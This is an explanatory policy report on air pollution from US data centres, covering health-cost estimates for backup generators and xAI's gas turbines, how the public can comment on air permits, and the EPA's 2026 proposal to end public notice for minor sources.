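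DEQ did not try to work out how much of the pollution came from data centres, and these sensors probably can't resolve the dispute over VA2. The largest rise in the Cork and Dominici study, 0.137 micrograms, would be too small to detect among daily readings that vary by several micrograms. The sensors are more likely to detect a cluster of generators running together in a blackout, though one nitrogen dioxide sensor agreed poorly with the official monitor beside it.

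### Generators and the power plants behind them

Han and colleagues estimated that Virginia's backup generators, if they emit 10% of their permitted tons, cause 13 to 19 deaths a year and $220–300 million in health costs, spread over many states. At the 4% to 7% that the university researchers found, they would cause about 5 to 13 deaths. If the generators emitted all their permitted tons, perhaps in a long regional blackout, the health costs would be $2.2–3.0 billion. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* gives a similar worst case of 177 deaths a year.

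One gas plant can emit about as much PM2.5 as a large number of generators. Virginia's data-centre generators had permits to emit about 600 tons of PM2.5 at the end of 2024, according to Han and colleagues. If they emit 7% of that, their total is 42 tons, compared with an estimated 39 tons from the gas plant VA2. However, the generators emit far more NOx, which later forms particles.

The same study's national estimate is probably the best-known figure on the subject. Han and colleagues first posted the study in December 2024 as *The Unpaid Toll*, with an emphasis on forecasts for 2030. The current version, from 2026, uses 2028 instead. It puts the health cost of US data centres at $6.7 billion in 2023, with 433 deaths, and at $11.7–20.9 billion in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows, with about 1,300 deaths a year at the top of that range.

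More than 90% of the 2023 cost comes from power plants that supply the grid. Han and colleagues assigned data centres a share of each region's power-plant pollution in proportion to their electricity use. Some of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants generate power for data centres in Virginia. The highest cost per household in any county is about seven times the national average.

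The total is only about 1.3% of the health cost of all the fuel that US power plants, factories and buildings burn. Similarly, Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026) noted that none of the reports it covered found widespread environmental harm in the state.

Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that data centres caused $24.6 billion of harm in 2025, 80% of it from greenhouse gases. Air pollution accounts for the other $4.9 billion or so, all of it from power plants on the grid. Muller used the location and capacity of about 2,800 data centres and assumed that they draw 55% of their full power on average.

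Muller's estimate of the harm from air pollution per unit of electricity is a little over half of Han's. Part of the gap comes from the dollar value placed on a death. Han's total works out at about $15 million per death, including the cost of illnesses. Muller also used power plants' 2025 emissions of NOx and sulphur dioxide, while COBRA relies on projections that reflect regulations as of May 2018.

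### Southaven from space

No official monitor has measured nitrogen dioxide close to xAI's unpermitted turbines in Southaven. The nearest recently active one is 25 kilometres away. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, instead used satellites, which measure the nitrogen dioxide in the whole column of air above a place.

One study compared the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with the air 10 to 20 kilometres away, on the same days and at the same hours in 2024, 2025 and 2026. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. This was the most unusual rise among 656 urban locations in the country. The rise more than doubled in August and September.

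There is strong evidence that xAI's turbines caused the rise in pollution. The increase got larger as xAI added turbines without catalysts, spread downwind, and was greatest when the wind was weak. Two nearby gas plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Two thirds of them live in Tennessee, and 76% are Black.

To estimate deaths, which the satellites did not measure, Qiang and colleagues first listed the turbines on the site and estimated how hard each one ran. This gave about 2,100 tons of NOx a year, less than half the highest figure for the fleet's potential to emit. Gas deliveries to the site gave a range consistent with that total. The researchers then used InMAP, an air pollution model, to estimate 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Fewer than one in five of the deaths would be in Mississippi,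 whose regulator let the turbines run.

The Southaven total is close to the one for VA2, although the Southaven turbines emit more than 20 times the NOx that VA2's permit allows. This is partly because far more people live around VA2, and partly because Cork and Dominici counted the particles that come straight from the stacks, while Qiang and colleagues did not. Qiang and colleagues also left out ozone and the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma. Because of these omissions, the Southaven total is probably too low.

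Grid power, the alternative to the turbines, also pollutes. Per unit of electricity, NOx from the turbines does about 3.6 times as much harm as NOx from the grid. When Qiang and colleagues also counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the harm from the two sources was about equal in their main model, because the region still burns coal. With catalysts on every turbine, the turbines would do less harm than the grid.

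Catalysts would prevent about 88% of the deaths from the fleet's NOx. On a new turbine, the health benefits take nine or ten years to cover the catalyst's cost, and over 30 years they reach about 1.5 times the cost. A regulator who considers only a turbine's one-year stay at a site will conclude that the catalyst costs more than it is worth, even though the turbine may then run elsewhere for decades.

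### What would change the estimates

The studies make very different assumptions about running time and about power plants elsewhere.

| Study | How much the equipment runs | Grid power plants counted? | Estimated harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cork and Dominici, VA2 | Enough to reach every permit limit | No | 3.4–6.5 deaths, $53–99 million |
| Han and colleagues, Virginia generators | 10% of permitted emissions | No | 13–19 deaths, $220–300 million |
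| Sierra Club, Virginia generators | Enough to reach every permit limit | No | Up to 177 deaths |
| Han and colleagues, all US data centres, 2023 | Generators at 10% of permitted emissions | Yes | 433 deaths, $6.7 billion |
| Muller, all US data centres, 2025 | No on-site equipment counted | Yes | About $4.9 billion, without greenhouse gases |
| Qiang and colleagues, Southaven | Estimated actual use, spring and summer 2026 | No, except as a comparison | 4.4 deaths, $49 million |

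Running hours matter most for backup generators. Grid emergencies and planned outages could push the generators well above 10% of their limits, and the deaths would rise in proportion.

The choice of dose-response function can double the estimated harm. When Qiang and colleagues switched to one from a more recent study of US adults, their estimate rose from 4.4 deaths to 8.5. A steeper function added about $6 billion to Muller's total, more than doubling the part that comes from air pollution.

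On-site gas plants could raise the national death toll from data centres. Han and colleagues left them out of their estimate because few were running. Qiang and colleagues estimate that each gigawatt of turbines without catalysts, in a place like Southaven, causes about 3.4 deaths a year. At that rate, ten gigawatts would cause about 34 deaths a year, roughly the number that Han and colleagues attribute to all the country's data-centre backup generators combined in 2023. Plants with catalysts would cause far fewer.

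Better measurements would also help, starting with particle tests on the turbines at VA2, where the whole dispute depends on a calculated figure. In Southaven, Qiang and colleagues expect nitrogen dioxide to fall clearly once xAI retires the turbines without catalysts. If it doesn't, something other than the turbines caused part of the rise in nitrogen dioxide.

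## How can the public take part in a permit decision?

Anyone can comment on most draft air permits, usually for 30 days, and can speak at a hearing if the agency holds one. Comments have changed the terms of data-centre permits in South Carolina and North Carolina. Opposition alone did not stop a permit in either of the best-known disputes, both over gas turbines for xAI. The health department in Memphis issued its permit after receiving more than 1,000 comments. Mississippi's permit board approved a larger plant three weeks after a hearing at which nobody spoke in favour.

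### The draft permit

The developer first submits an application that lists the equipment, its emissions and any limits the developer will accept. The air agency's engineers check the figures and write a draft permit. Neighbours may hear nothing until the draft is ready, and by then the agency has usually made a provisional decision to approve the project.

Mississippi's regulator, MDEQ, had xAI's Southaven application for four months before it finished a draft permit. On 22 December 2025 an MDEQ official sent the draft to the EPA and asked for any comments by 6 January, which left the federal reviewers two weeks over Christmas. He wrote that his managers wanted the draft out for public notice by 15 January, according to emails quoted by the Tri-State Defender (2026), a Memphis newspaper.

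### Notice and 30 days to comment

Section 51.161 of the EPA's regulations sets the minimum for public notice (eCFR, *Public availability of information*, current to 8 July 2026). The air agency must make available the information the developer submitted and its own analysis of the effect on the air, including its "proposed approval or disapproval", either at a place in the affected area or on a website. It must announce the documents by "prominent advertisement in the area affected" and take comments for 30 days. It must also notify the EPA and other air agencies in the region, which for Southaven probably included the one in Memphis.

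The rule does not distinguish between major and minor sources. The EPA interprets it as covering minor sources, as does Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Minor NSR Public Participation Requirements* (2026), written by former EPA staff. The EPA proposed in July 2026 to drop the requirement for minor sources, and nearly 200 groups were urging it to withdraw the proposal in late August, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Coalition Urges EPA to Keep Public Participation Requirements for Air Permits* (2026).

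State practice is looser than the rule, which requires a 30-day public comment period for every minor source. When the EPA met state and local air agencies in 2022 and 2023, many were surprised to learn of this requirement, according to EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026). Some agencies took comments on all minor sources, some on none, and others only on certain kinds, such as synthetic minor sources or sites near sensitive places. Because so many data centres are synthetic minors, their neighbours may have a better chance of notice than people living near other small sources.

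The notice is often short, typically giving the permit number, the address, a contact and instructions for requesting a hearing. Anyone who wants to look for mistakes needs to read the application and the agency's analysis, which should show how many engines the developer plans, how long they may run and what emission rates the engineers assumed.

### General permits

If a developer uses a general permit or a permit by rule, the public may never get to comment on that specific site. The agency usually takes comments only once, when it writes the standard terms for the whole category. Backup generators suit this approach because the engines are much the same from site to site. But comments on the category can't address conditions around a particular site, such as a school next door or ten other sites on the same road.

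States can still ask the public about individual sites. In June 2026, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality held a hearing on whether a company called Magnolia Materials should get coverage under general permits (*June 10 2026 Public Hearing Transcript*, 2026). That was not a data centre, but nothing about a general permit would prevent a state from holding a similar hearing for one. On tribal land, the EPA's rules for general permits require the company to notify the tribe and post the approval letter at the site.

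### Hearings

Section 51.161 does not require a hearing for a minor source, so state or local rules and the agency determine whether residents get one. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, classed xAI's first data centre as a minor source. As local groups campaigned against the turbines, the county's health director, Michelle Taylor, said she would schedule a hearing, Dries reports in *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*.

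The Clean Air Act requires a public hearing before anyone may build a major source of air pollution in an area with clean air (42 U.S.C. § 7475). Interested people may comment, in person or in writing, on the source's effect on the air, alternatives to it, the pollution controls and "other appropriate considerations". The agency must make the results of the air analysis available by the time of the hearing. EPA regulations take much the same approach to major sources in nonattainment areas.

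The reference to alternatives lets objectors ask, on the record, why the developer chose simple turbines over fuel cells or a grid connection, but it doesn't require the agency to prefer the cleaner option. A developer who accepts a 99-ton cap to remain a minor source also avoids this federal hearing requirement.

Hearings draw supporters as well as opponents. On 3 December 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection held a hearing in Shippingport on the air permit for Project Phoenix, a proposed data centre. Jad (2026) reported in *As residents worry about emissions, proposed Shippingport data center seeks air quality* that many people opposed the project, while building unions and economic development officials called it an invaluable opportunity for the county.

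### Comments that can change a permit

An air agency can act on a comment that shows the application breaks an air rule or the draft permit would not enforce one. The data-centre disputes described so far have involved four such faults.

| Fault in the draft | What the agency can do | Where objectors raised it |
|---|---|---|
| An emission rate is too low or untested | Correct the total or require a test | Spartanburg, over formaldehyde |
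| Some equipment is missing | Add it to the site's total | Memphis, over xAI's temporary turbines |
| One project has two permits | Treat all the equipment as one source | Project Jupiter, Covington and Richmond County |
| Nobody can check the limit | Require records, formulas or monitoring | Spartanburg, over the yearly caps |

The Spartanburg case, in South Carolina, is the clearest example of public comments working. Valara Holdings wanted to power a data centre with gas generators under a synthetic minor permit. It promised to emit less than 10 tons a year of any one hazardous pollutant, but projected formaldehyde emissions close to that limit. Commenters said the draft permit set yearly limits but no method for calculating emissions, so the company could exceed the limits unnoticed.

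The state maintained that the draft was already enforceable, but it changed the permit anyway. According to South Carolina Department of Environmental Services' *Response to Comments on Air Quality*, the final version:

- sets out the formulas for each month's emissions, and requires the company to send the state the figures it puts into them twice a year;
- requires a formaldehyde test within 180 days of starting up, with more tests later;
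- requires each catalyst to stay within a set temperature range while the engines run.

The formaldehyde test is probably the most valuable of these. When projected emissions are just under the threshold, a small underestimate of the emission rate would mean the site is a major source, and only a measurement can show whether it is. Valara also modelled formaldehyde in the surrounding air, which state rules did not require, and the modelled peak was 18% of the state's limit.

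The comments made it easier to find out whether the company keeps its promises, but they did not lower any cap or change the engines. Nobody asked for a hearing, so a few people who understood the draft well seem to have achieved this in writing. The argument over caps in Spartanburg continued, and the Southern Environmental Law Center has since objected to a 2026 draft there on similar grounds.

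In Richmond County, North Carolina, commenters won only one condition, that Duke Energy's engines may supply no one but Amazon. They would have achieved far more by persuading the state to count both companies' engines as one source, which could have forced the whole project into major review.

### Comments outside the agency's power

South Carolina's reply also lists what the department could not consider. Noise was a matter for the county, which has its own ordinance. Jobs and strain on the grid were outside the department's authority, and it could not require Valara to use solar panels or batteries. It also could not base its decision on "public opinions for or against a project".

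Other state agencies may have somewhat wider powers, but most of these limits follow from the Clean Air Act. Other regulators handle water use and electricity prices. An air agency has no test for whether another AI data centre is needed. Similarly, the jobs that union speakers promised in Shippingport would not help an application that failed the air rules.

Comments about health often get nowhere, even though health is the reason for the rules. When residents of Spartanburg raised the dangers of fine particles and formaldehyde, the department answered that the modelled pollution met every standard. Regulators would give the same answer to most of the estimates of deaths in the previous section, because those estimates assume that pollution does harm even where the air meets the standards. A commenter who can show that the model left out a nearby factory is much more likely to succeed than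 one who brings an estimate of deaths. Taylor said of her own department's decision that an air permit means only that the application meets "the legal requirement to pollute the environment".

How often comments change a permit is less clear. Some agencies told the EPA that minor sources attracted very few comments, most of them "insubstantial or non-actionable". But those agencies were explaining why they did not want to take more comments, and they were describing all minor sources, many of them tiny. Their experience is weak evidence for what happens when a data centre has dozens of engines and lawyers are reading the draft permit.

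### Title V: asking the EPA to object

The public can comment on a major source's draft Title V operating permit and later petition the EPA. The state or local agency publishes the draft and takes comments for at least 30 days. EPA's *Final Revisions to the Petition Provisions of the Title V Permitting Program* summarises the rule requiring the agency to answer significant comments in writing. The EPA then has 45 days to object to the permit. If it doesn't, anyone has the next 60 days to petition it to object.

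*Guidance on Streamlining Title V Operating Permit Reviews* (Szabo, 2026) gives the example of a proposed permit that the EPA receives on 10 April 2026. The EPA's review ends on 26 May because the 45th day is a public holiday, and the public then has until 27 July to petition.

Szabo, the EPA's assistant administrator for air, wrote the memo in May 2026 to speed up the process. States may send a draft to the EPA on the day the public comment period opens, so the two reviews overlap. The EPA's regional offices may also tell a state early that they won't object, even if they have chosen not to review the permit. If nobody sends a significant comment, a state could therefore issue the permit soon after the 30 days end. If someone does send one, the state must answer it and send the permit back to the EPA for a new review.

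The memo does not change the public's 60-day petition period, which always begins after the EPA's full 45 days for review, even if the EPA finishes early. But the permit may already be in force by then, and a petition does not suspend it.

A petition to the EPA can raise only objections that somebody made "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period, unless nobody could practicably have raised them in time, according to U.S. Code's *Sec. 7661d*. A comment that simply opposes the project is not enough to support a petition. EPA's *Title V Petitions* explains that the petitioner must also show where the state's answer fell short. If the EPA grants the petition and objects, the state has to correct the permit.

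A Title V petition usually can't reopen the construction permit. The EPA's position is that the permit's terms are settled if the public could comment on it and challenge it in court. If the state issued it without public comment, a petitioner may be able to challenge it through Title V. States that skip public comment run that risk with larger minor sources, such as a site capped at 240 tons, but not with a data centre capped at 99 tons, which normally needs no Title V permit.

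### Memphis

*Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025) reports that the Shelby County Health Department received more than 1,000 comments on xAI's application. The department forecast that it would take about 60 days to consider them, and on 2 July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines. Opponents said the department had ignored the other turbines on the site, which had no permit.

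On 16 July the Southern Environmental Law Center filed an appeal on behalf of the NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, challenging both the permit and the department's decisions about the unpermitted turbines (NAACP, 2025). The appeal went to the county's Air Pollution Control Board, whose members are appointed by the mayors of Memphis and Shelby County. This gave the opponents a hearing before people who had not issued the permit.

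The board met for seven hours on 15 December 2025. Hundreds of people were in the room that morning. The board voted 6–1 for xAI and the department, which had asked it to dismiss the appeal. The Tri-State Defender reported that xAI had removed the temporary turbines by then, and that this weighed in the company's favour. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on such turbines was "clear as mud". The department's lawyer said the EPA had told the department that temporary turbines needed no permit.

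The opponents' lawyers said the board had dismissed the case without considering the law on its merits, but the newspaper's account suggests that most members accepted xAI's argument that the rules were unclear. If so, the timing was unlucky for the appeal, because a month later the EPA wrote that it had historically regulated portable turbines as stationary sources. That is hard to reconcile with what the department's lawyer said.

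### Southaven

The Southaven permit was for a major source, so the public had a right to a hearing, which took place in the town on 17 February 2026. Rozier (2026) reported that a couple of hundred people came and that nobody spoke in favour of the permit in two and a half hours.

A state permit board of seven appointees from several state agencies was responsible for the decision on xAI's Southaven permit, according to Our Tupelo's *Public gives resounding no to proposed xAI Southaven permit* (2026). The board met on 10 March, an election day in Mississippi, in Jackson, nearly three hours from Southaven. According to NAACP's *Letter of Protest on Election Day hearing* (2026), MDEQ emailed notice of the meeting on 5 March, and board members received 1,600 pages of public opposition only days before it.

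The February session probably met the legal requirement for a hearing, so the complaints about its date and place are mainly about fairness. The complaint about the 1,600 pages goes further, because residents who comment expect the people who decide to have time to consider what they wrote.

Several residents travelled to Jackson to speak, and the board approved the permit unanimously. The Mississippi Free Press article *Mississippi permit board grants xAI’s request for 41 Southaven gas turbines* reported complaints about noise and sleep as well as pollution. Noise was unlikely to affect the decision on an air permit. Regulators and the company said the plant would stay within the air standards, based on the permit's pollution controls and modelling, and xAI's representative said it went beyond what the law requires.

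On 9 April the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on behalf of the NAACP, Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition, a residents' group. On technical grounds, they argued that xAI's modelling understated pollution from the plant and left out some pollution from other sources nearby. They also argued that MDEQ should have required offsets because the Memphis area fails the federal ozone standard. MDEQ had reviewed the plant under the rules for clean-air areas, which do not normally require offsets.

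An air agency has the power to act on objections like these. But in Mississippi the appeal went back to the board that had approved the permit. The board heard testimony on 9 and 10 November and then upheld its decision, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, which uses the company's newer name. Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* reported that the regulator had ruled in favour of itself.

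Memphis residents could speak in Mississippi, and some did, but neither their county nor their state had a vote on the permit. LaTricea Adams, who runs Young, Gifted & Green, said Memphis "was never given a seat at the table".

The opponents should get another chance to comment when the plant needs its Title V permit, and could then petition the EPA. However, the construction permit has already been through public comment, so the EPA would probably decline to reopen the modelling or the offsets. The opponents would most likely have to go to court to get a new decision on those.

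## What would the EPA's 2026 proposal on public notice change?

The proposal would let states stop asking the public about minor permits, the kind that most data centres get. The EPA published the proposed rule on 7 July 2026 and accepted comments until 21 August. The rule was not final by 6 October, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026). The final version was expected in 2027, according to *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 3 September. Until the rule is final, the federal requirement for public notice and 30 days of comment applies.

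Jones reports that Chemical & Engineering News counted more than 4,200 comments by the deadline. The American Petroleum Institute, Ohio and South Carolina supported the EPA's position. Arizona, nearly 200 environmental and community groups, and a network of former EPA staff opposed it.

### What a state could drop

Under current EPA regulations, a state plan must provide for public notice and comment, even for minor sources, to be approved. The EPA proposes to remove that requirement for minor sources. Each air agency would decide whether to tell the public about a project, at what stage, and how long to take comments. A state could end public participation for every minor permit, keep it for some, or leave its rules alone, and the EPA could approve the plan in each case.

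The proposal makes no exception for synthetic minor sources, which would be major sources without their permit limits. It would treat a data centre with a 99-ton cap on NOx the same as a laundromat. EPA spokesperson Carolyn Holran told the Associated Press that the proposal does not single out data centres and also covers laundromats, car repair shops, landfills and steel mills.

The proposal's draft text would also end notice to the EPA for minor sources, as the former EPA staff at the Environmental Protection Network point out in *EPN Comments on Minor New Source Review Program* (2026). Neighbouring agencies would presumably stop receiving notice as well, which matters where exhaust crosses a state line, as it does around Memphis.

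### What would stay the same

The EPA lists several things that the rule would not touch:

- **Major sources.** The public could still comment on construction permits for these.
- **Title V.** The rules on commenting and petitioning the EPA would not change.
- **Tribal land.** The EPA's own rules there require comment on draft permits for individual minor sources. The EPA has asked whether it should loosen them in a separate rule.
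- **Emission limits.** Every source would still have to meet them, and states would still have to protect the national air quality standards.
- **Existing state rules.** These would stay in force until a state changed them and the EPA approved the change.

In a state that follows the federal requirement, nothing would change as soon as the EPA finished the rule. The effect would be quicker in a state that already skips notice, because the rule would remove the federal requirement that the state is failing to meet. In 2021 the EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that Oklahoma was issuing individual synthetic minor permits without first taking public comments, which federal rules require. EPA staff said other agencies might be doing the same.

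### How a state would use the freedom

A state that wanted to cut back public notice would have to change its approved plan in four steps:

1. The air agency drafts the new rule, announces it and holds a public hearing.
2. The governor's representative sends it to the EPA with an explanation of how it complies with federal and state law.
3. The EPA checks that the state's programme as a whole still protects the air standards. Section 110(l) of the Clean Air Act forbids it to approve a change that would interfere with meeting them.
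4. The EPA publishes its proposed decision, takes comments and then decides. Opponents can challenge the decision in court.

The third step might not be hard to pass. The EPA regards rules on public notice as generally "administrative or procedural", so a state might only have to explain in writing that the change is procedural, will not affect emissions and will not interfere with related requirements of the Act. A state that thought public comments did affect air quality would have to do a longer analysis, which might cover the pollutants involved, the local weather and how much industry the area already has.

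The Environmental Protection Network argues that this puts the EPA's "thumb heavily on the scale" against keeping notice. That is only partly right. A state that keeps its present rules doesn't have to send the EPA anything, but a state that wants to cut them back has a good reason to describe public comment as merely procedural, whatever its staff believe.

The network also argues that a hearing on a state's rules can't replace notice of a particular project. Few people will attend a hearing about permit procedures in case somebody plans a data centre near them years later. This matters legally because an agency that reverses a long-standing policy must consider the people who have relied on it. The EPA believes the change affects no legitimate reliance, since no state has to act and any state that does must consult the public. That doesn't really answer the objection, because residents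 have relied since 1973 on the chance to comment on a specific plant before anyone builds it.

### The EPA's legal argument

The EPA argues that Congress never required public comment on minor sources and probably gave the EPA no power to require it. The only provision that requires states to review minor sources is section 110(a)(2)(C) of the Clean Air Act, under which each state plan must provide for "regulation" of the construction of any stationary source "as necessary" to achieve the national standards. The EPA reads "as necessary" as leaving the details to the states. It takes "regulation" to mean restrictions, such as emission limits, and not the procedure for setting them.

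The EPA then compares this short provision with the longer ones on major sources. Congress expressly required public hearings for major sources in clean-air areas and when states write their plans. Courts usually presume that Congress acts on purpose when it puts a requirement in one part of a law and leaves it out of another.

The EPA says the requirement covers minor sources because of when it was written. The agency adopted it in June 1973, after a court ordered the EPA to re-examine state plans it had already approved. The law did not yet separate major from minor sources, and the court and the EPA were mainly worried about the heaviest polluters. Congress created a separate programme for major sources in 1977, but the EPA never rewrote the 1973 text to match, and now calls it "in part a historical remnant".

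The last step of the EPA's argument relies on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Before that ruling, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but judges must now find the best reading themselves. The EPA contends that, under the best reading of section 110(a)(2)(C), the Act "does not appear to allow" it to require public comment on minor sources.

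If a court agreed with the EPA that it lacks the power to require public notice, only Congress could restore the requirement. A later administration could have restored it with a new rule if the EPA had argued only that notice was a poor use of time.

#### The replies

Arizona Department of Environmental Quality (2026) made perhaps the best legal reply, which is that the Act does not expressly require public comment for major sources in nonattainment areas either. The EPA requires it by regulation and is not proposing to stop. In a footnote, the EPA explains that it treats the two major-source programmes alike because they have a similar structure and purpose. That may be a good reason for the requirement, but it also means that the EPA can require public comment where the Act is silent. The EPA could answer that Congress at least required permits for major sources, which it did not do for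 minor sources.

The Environmental Protection Network noted that the EPA hedges by saying it believes public participation is not "generally" necessary to meet the air standards, and "typically" will not be. If participation is sometimes necessary, the Act requires it in those cases, but the EPA has not explained how it would identify them. The EPA plans to judge each state plan as a whole, but also says it would not expect any plan to include public comment on minor sources.

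The network also disputes that the rule is a remnant. The EPA revised the text in 1986 and 2016 and kept the requirement both times. In 1986 it defended the need to be notified about minor sources because many of them together could significantly affect air quality. An agency may change its position if it gives a reasonable explanation, but the network argues that the EPA has offered no data.

The network also makes a weaker argument based on section 127 of the Act, which requires state plans to include ways of telling people about the dangers of polluted air and how they can take part in efforts to improve it. A state could probably do that with general information, without announcing each permit.

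### What air agencies told the EPA

The EPA also relies on meetings it held with state and local air agencies in 2022 and 2023. According to its preamble, the explanation published with the rule, some agencies doubted that they had the staff and money to offer 30 days of comment on every minor source. They also worried that too many notices about trivial projects would discourage people from taking part at all. The EPA writes that "most air agencies" concluded that their existing practices already suited local conditions.

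The Environmental Protection Network compared this with the summary of the meetings in the EPA's files, which attributes such views to "some" or "multiple" agencies, never to most. The network's inference that most agencies therefore value public notice is too strong, because the others may not have spoken. Its objection that the EPA consulted only the agencies that have to give notice, and nobody who receives it, is better founded.

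Public Citizen, a consumer group that filed comments with five partner organisations in Texas, makes a more serious allegation. It says former EPA employees on its staff asked current ones about the meetings and were told that the participants reached no consensus for ending public participation, and that EPA staff who had taken part were surprised to see their work used this way. This account is second-hand and unattributed, so it is weak evidence. The meeting records might settle the matter. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Southern Environmental Law Center requested them on 16 July under the Freedom of Information Act, but Public Citizen says the EPA asked for more time and had released nothing when the group filed its comments.

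The agencies' complaint matters more than the dispute over "most". Even in the EPA's account, they objected to giving 30 days' notice of everything, which supports exempting small sources but is a poor argument for having no federal minimum.

### How much time and money would it save?

In its news release, EPA (2026) described the permitting process as already cumbersome and wrote that unnecessary notices "only slow down the process". The agency has given no estimate of the hours or costs involved, and in the preamble to the proposal it asks the states to supply those figures.

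A developer would directly save the 30-day comment period and the time the agency takes to respond to comments. That is about a month if nobody comments, but it can be much longer if many people do. The health department in Memphis expected to need about 60 days to consider the comments on xAI's first permit, which would bring the total to about three months.

By Thomas's estimate of AI revenue, opening a month earlier is worth $250–300 million to a 300-megawatt site. The developer gains that money only if the air permit is what is holding the project up, and many sites are also waiting for equipment or a grid connection.

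The saving for air agencies is less certain. They handle many approvals, and the Texas regulator alone issued 7,855 air authorisations in 2025, according to Public Citizen. But agencies have been able to post the documents online since 2016, so giving notice costs little. Agencies say small sources attract very few comments, so most of the staff time must go on the permits that people care about. The EPA also cites state budget shortfalls as a reason to cut the work. Public Citizen replies that states can charge applicants enough to cover it.

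In its news release, the EPA promises support for "American economic development and energy dominance". That is hard to reconcile with its statement in the preamble that it does not expect the changes to affect energy suppliers, distributors or users.

Developers might gain more from avoiding opposition than from saving 30 days. Rives cites a count by Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, of 75 data centres worth about $130 billion that local opposition disrupted in the first three months of 2026. Zoning disputes probably account for many of those, but an air permit notice is one way opponents find out about a project.

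### Does "minor" mean small?

The EPA's best practical argument is that most minor sources really are small. A 30-day public process for a car repair shop does little to protect public health, and even the Environmental Protection Network accepts that some minor sources may not need public notice.

This argument applies poorly to data centres. Minor permits for Amazon in Virginia's Data Center Alley allow its backup generators to emit a total of 4,200 tons a year, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The threshold for major review there is 100 tons per source, so the permits must cover more than 40 separate sources. Actual emissions are much lower, at about 170 to 290 tons if Amazon's generators emit the 4% to 7% of permitted totals that researchers found across Northern Virginia.

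(The Tribune also reports that minor sources can emit 250 tons of *hazardous* pollutants. That figure applies to common pollutants such as NOx, and the limits for hazardous ones are far lower.)

Gas plants can also be minor sources. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, recently got minor permits for two new ones, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA should withdraw proposal that would erase public notice and comment*. Holran's own list of minor sources includes steel mills and landfills, which fits poorly with the news release's description of projects with "limited environmental impact".

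As a compromise, the Environmental Protection Network suggested keeping the public notice requirement at least for synthetic minor sources, as some states already do. This would exempt laundromats but keep notice for data centres, which answers most of the agencies' complaints. The network would also keep notice for changes at major sources with a record of breaking the rules.

The EPA invited alternatives, so it could adopt this one in the final rule, but doing so would conflict with its legal argument. If the Act does not allow the EPA to require public comment on minor sources, it can't require comment on synthetic minor ones either. The EPA would have to make the weaker claim that it may require comment but usually need not.

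A coalition led by the Southern Environmental Law Center went much further than the network. In joint legal comments, which the law firm Mitchell Williams summarised, thirteen of its groups asked the EPA to withdraw the proposal and make states follow the existing rule. They also argued that most limits that exist only on paper can't lawfully exempt a source from major review. If a court accepted that, many data centres with synthetic minor permits would need major ones. The EPA is very unlikely to accept it, since its own guidance has long allowed such limits.

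### Who would catch the mistakes?

The opponents' strongest argument concerns synthetic minor permits. A source with such a permit counts as minor only if somebody calculated its emissions correctly and wrote limits that inspectors can check. The Environmental Protection Network lists the places where a data-centre permit can go wrong, including the assumed running hours, the class of the generators and the decision about which equipment belongs to one site. Objectors raised these issues in Covington, Spartanburg and Richmond County. Without public notice, the air agency's staff may be the only people who check for such errors.

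The EPA is unlikely to fill that gap. It told its inspector general that it does little routine checking of minor permits, but does look at those that attract public comments or press coverage. Under the proposal, the EPA would lose both the notices that prompt those comments and its own copy. In 2021, by contrast, the inspector general recommended that the EPA oversee synthetic minor permits more closely.

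Arizona's evidence is the most useful because its regulator has no obvious interest in more paperwork. A recent minor permit for Aluminum Dynamics drew 827 submissions from 637 people, and the state added monitoring requirements in response. After comments on a UNS Electric power station, the state added an hourly limit on NOx to protect the one-hour standard for nitrogen dioxide. The second case bears directly on the legal question of whether public comment is ever "necessary" to meet the air standards.

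The coalition's comments list nearly 50 cases in which public input led to stronger permits, according to the Center for Biological Diversity. The cases show that outsiders have found mistakes made by agencies, but not how often comments help, because advocates chose the cases and states issue thousands of minor permits a year.

Notice can also be useful without changing a permit's terms. In November 2025, Georgia's regulators posted a notice about the Covington data centre, as federal law requires, which prompted a local group, Sustainable Newton, to investigate. Its president, Maurice Carter, heard about construction at the site in June 2026 and drove there to take photographs. Later aerial pictures led the state to order VoltaGrid to stop installing gas engines without a permit. Carter told Rives that the EPA's proposal could make such notices harder to get.

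The EPA replies that the proposal does not alter emission standards and that states would still have to ensure every source complies. That is true, but it does not explain how anyone would find out about an agency's error. The preamble mentions one safeguard, the chance to challenge such permits later through Title V, but this does not help with most data centres capped below 100 tons.

Air agencies also told the EPA that public notice is "redundant" with zoning, watch groups and social media, according to the meeting summary that Public Citizen quotes. Zoning hearings reveal many data centres, but they do not include an engineer's calculation of emissions, and some places have no zoning. Jennifer Hadayia, who runs Air Alliance Houston, told The Texas Tribune that Houston has none, so residents have only the permit and the chance to take part in writing it.

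### What the states have said

Ohio, South Carolina and Arizona have taken public positions on the proposal, and none has said that it would end public notice.

| State | Position on the proposal | Present practice or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Opposes it, warning of a "patchwork" of rules | Takes comments on minor permits and values them |
| Ohio | Supports it | Takes comments for 30 days on all New Source Review permits; could continue, or tailor the process |
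| South Carolina | Opposes a blanket federal mandate | Says it takes public involvement seriously |
| Texas | Did not answer The Texas Tribune's questions | Adopted new rules on public participation in January 2026 |

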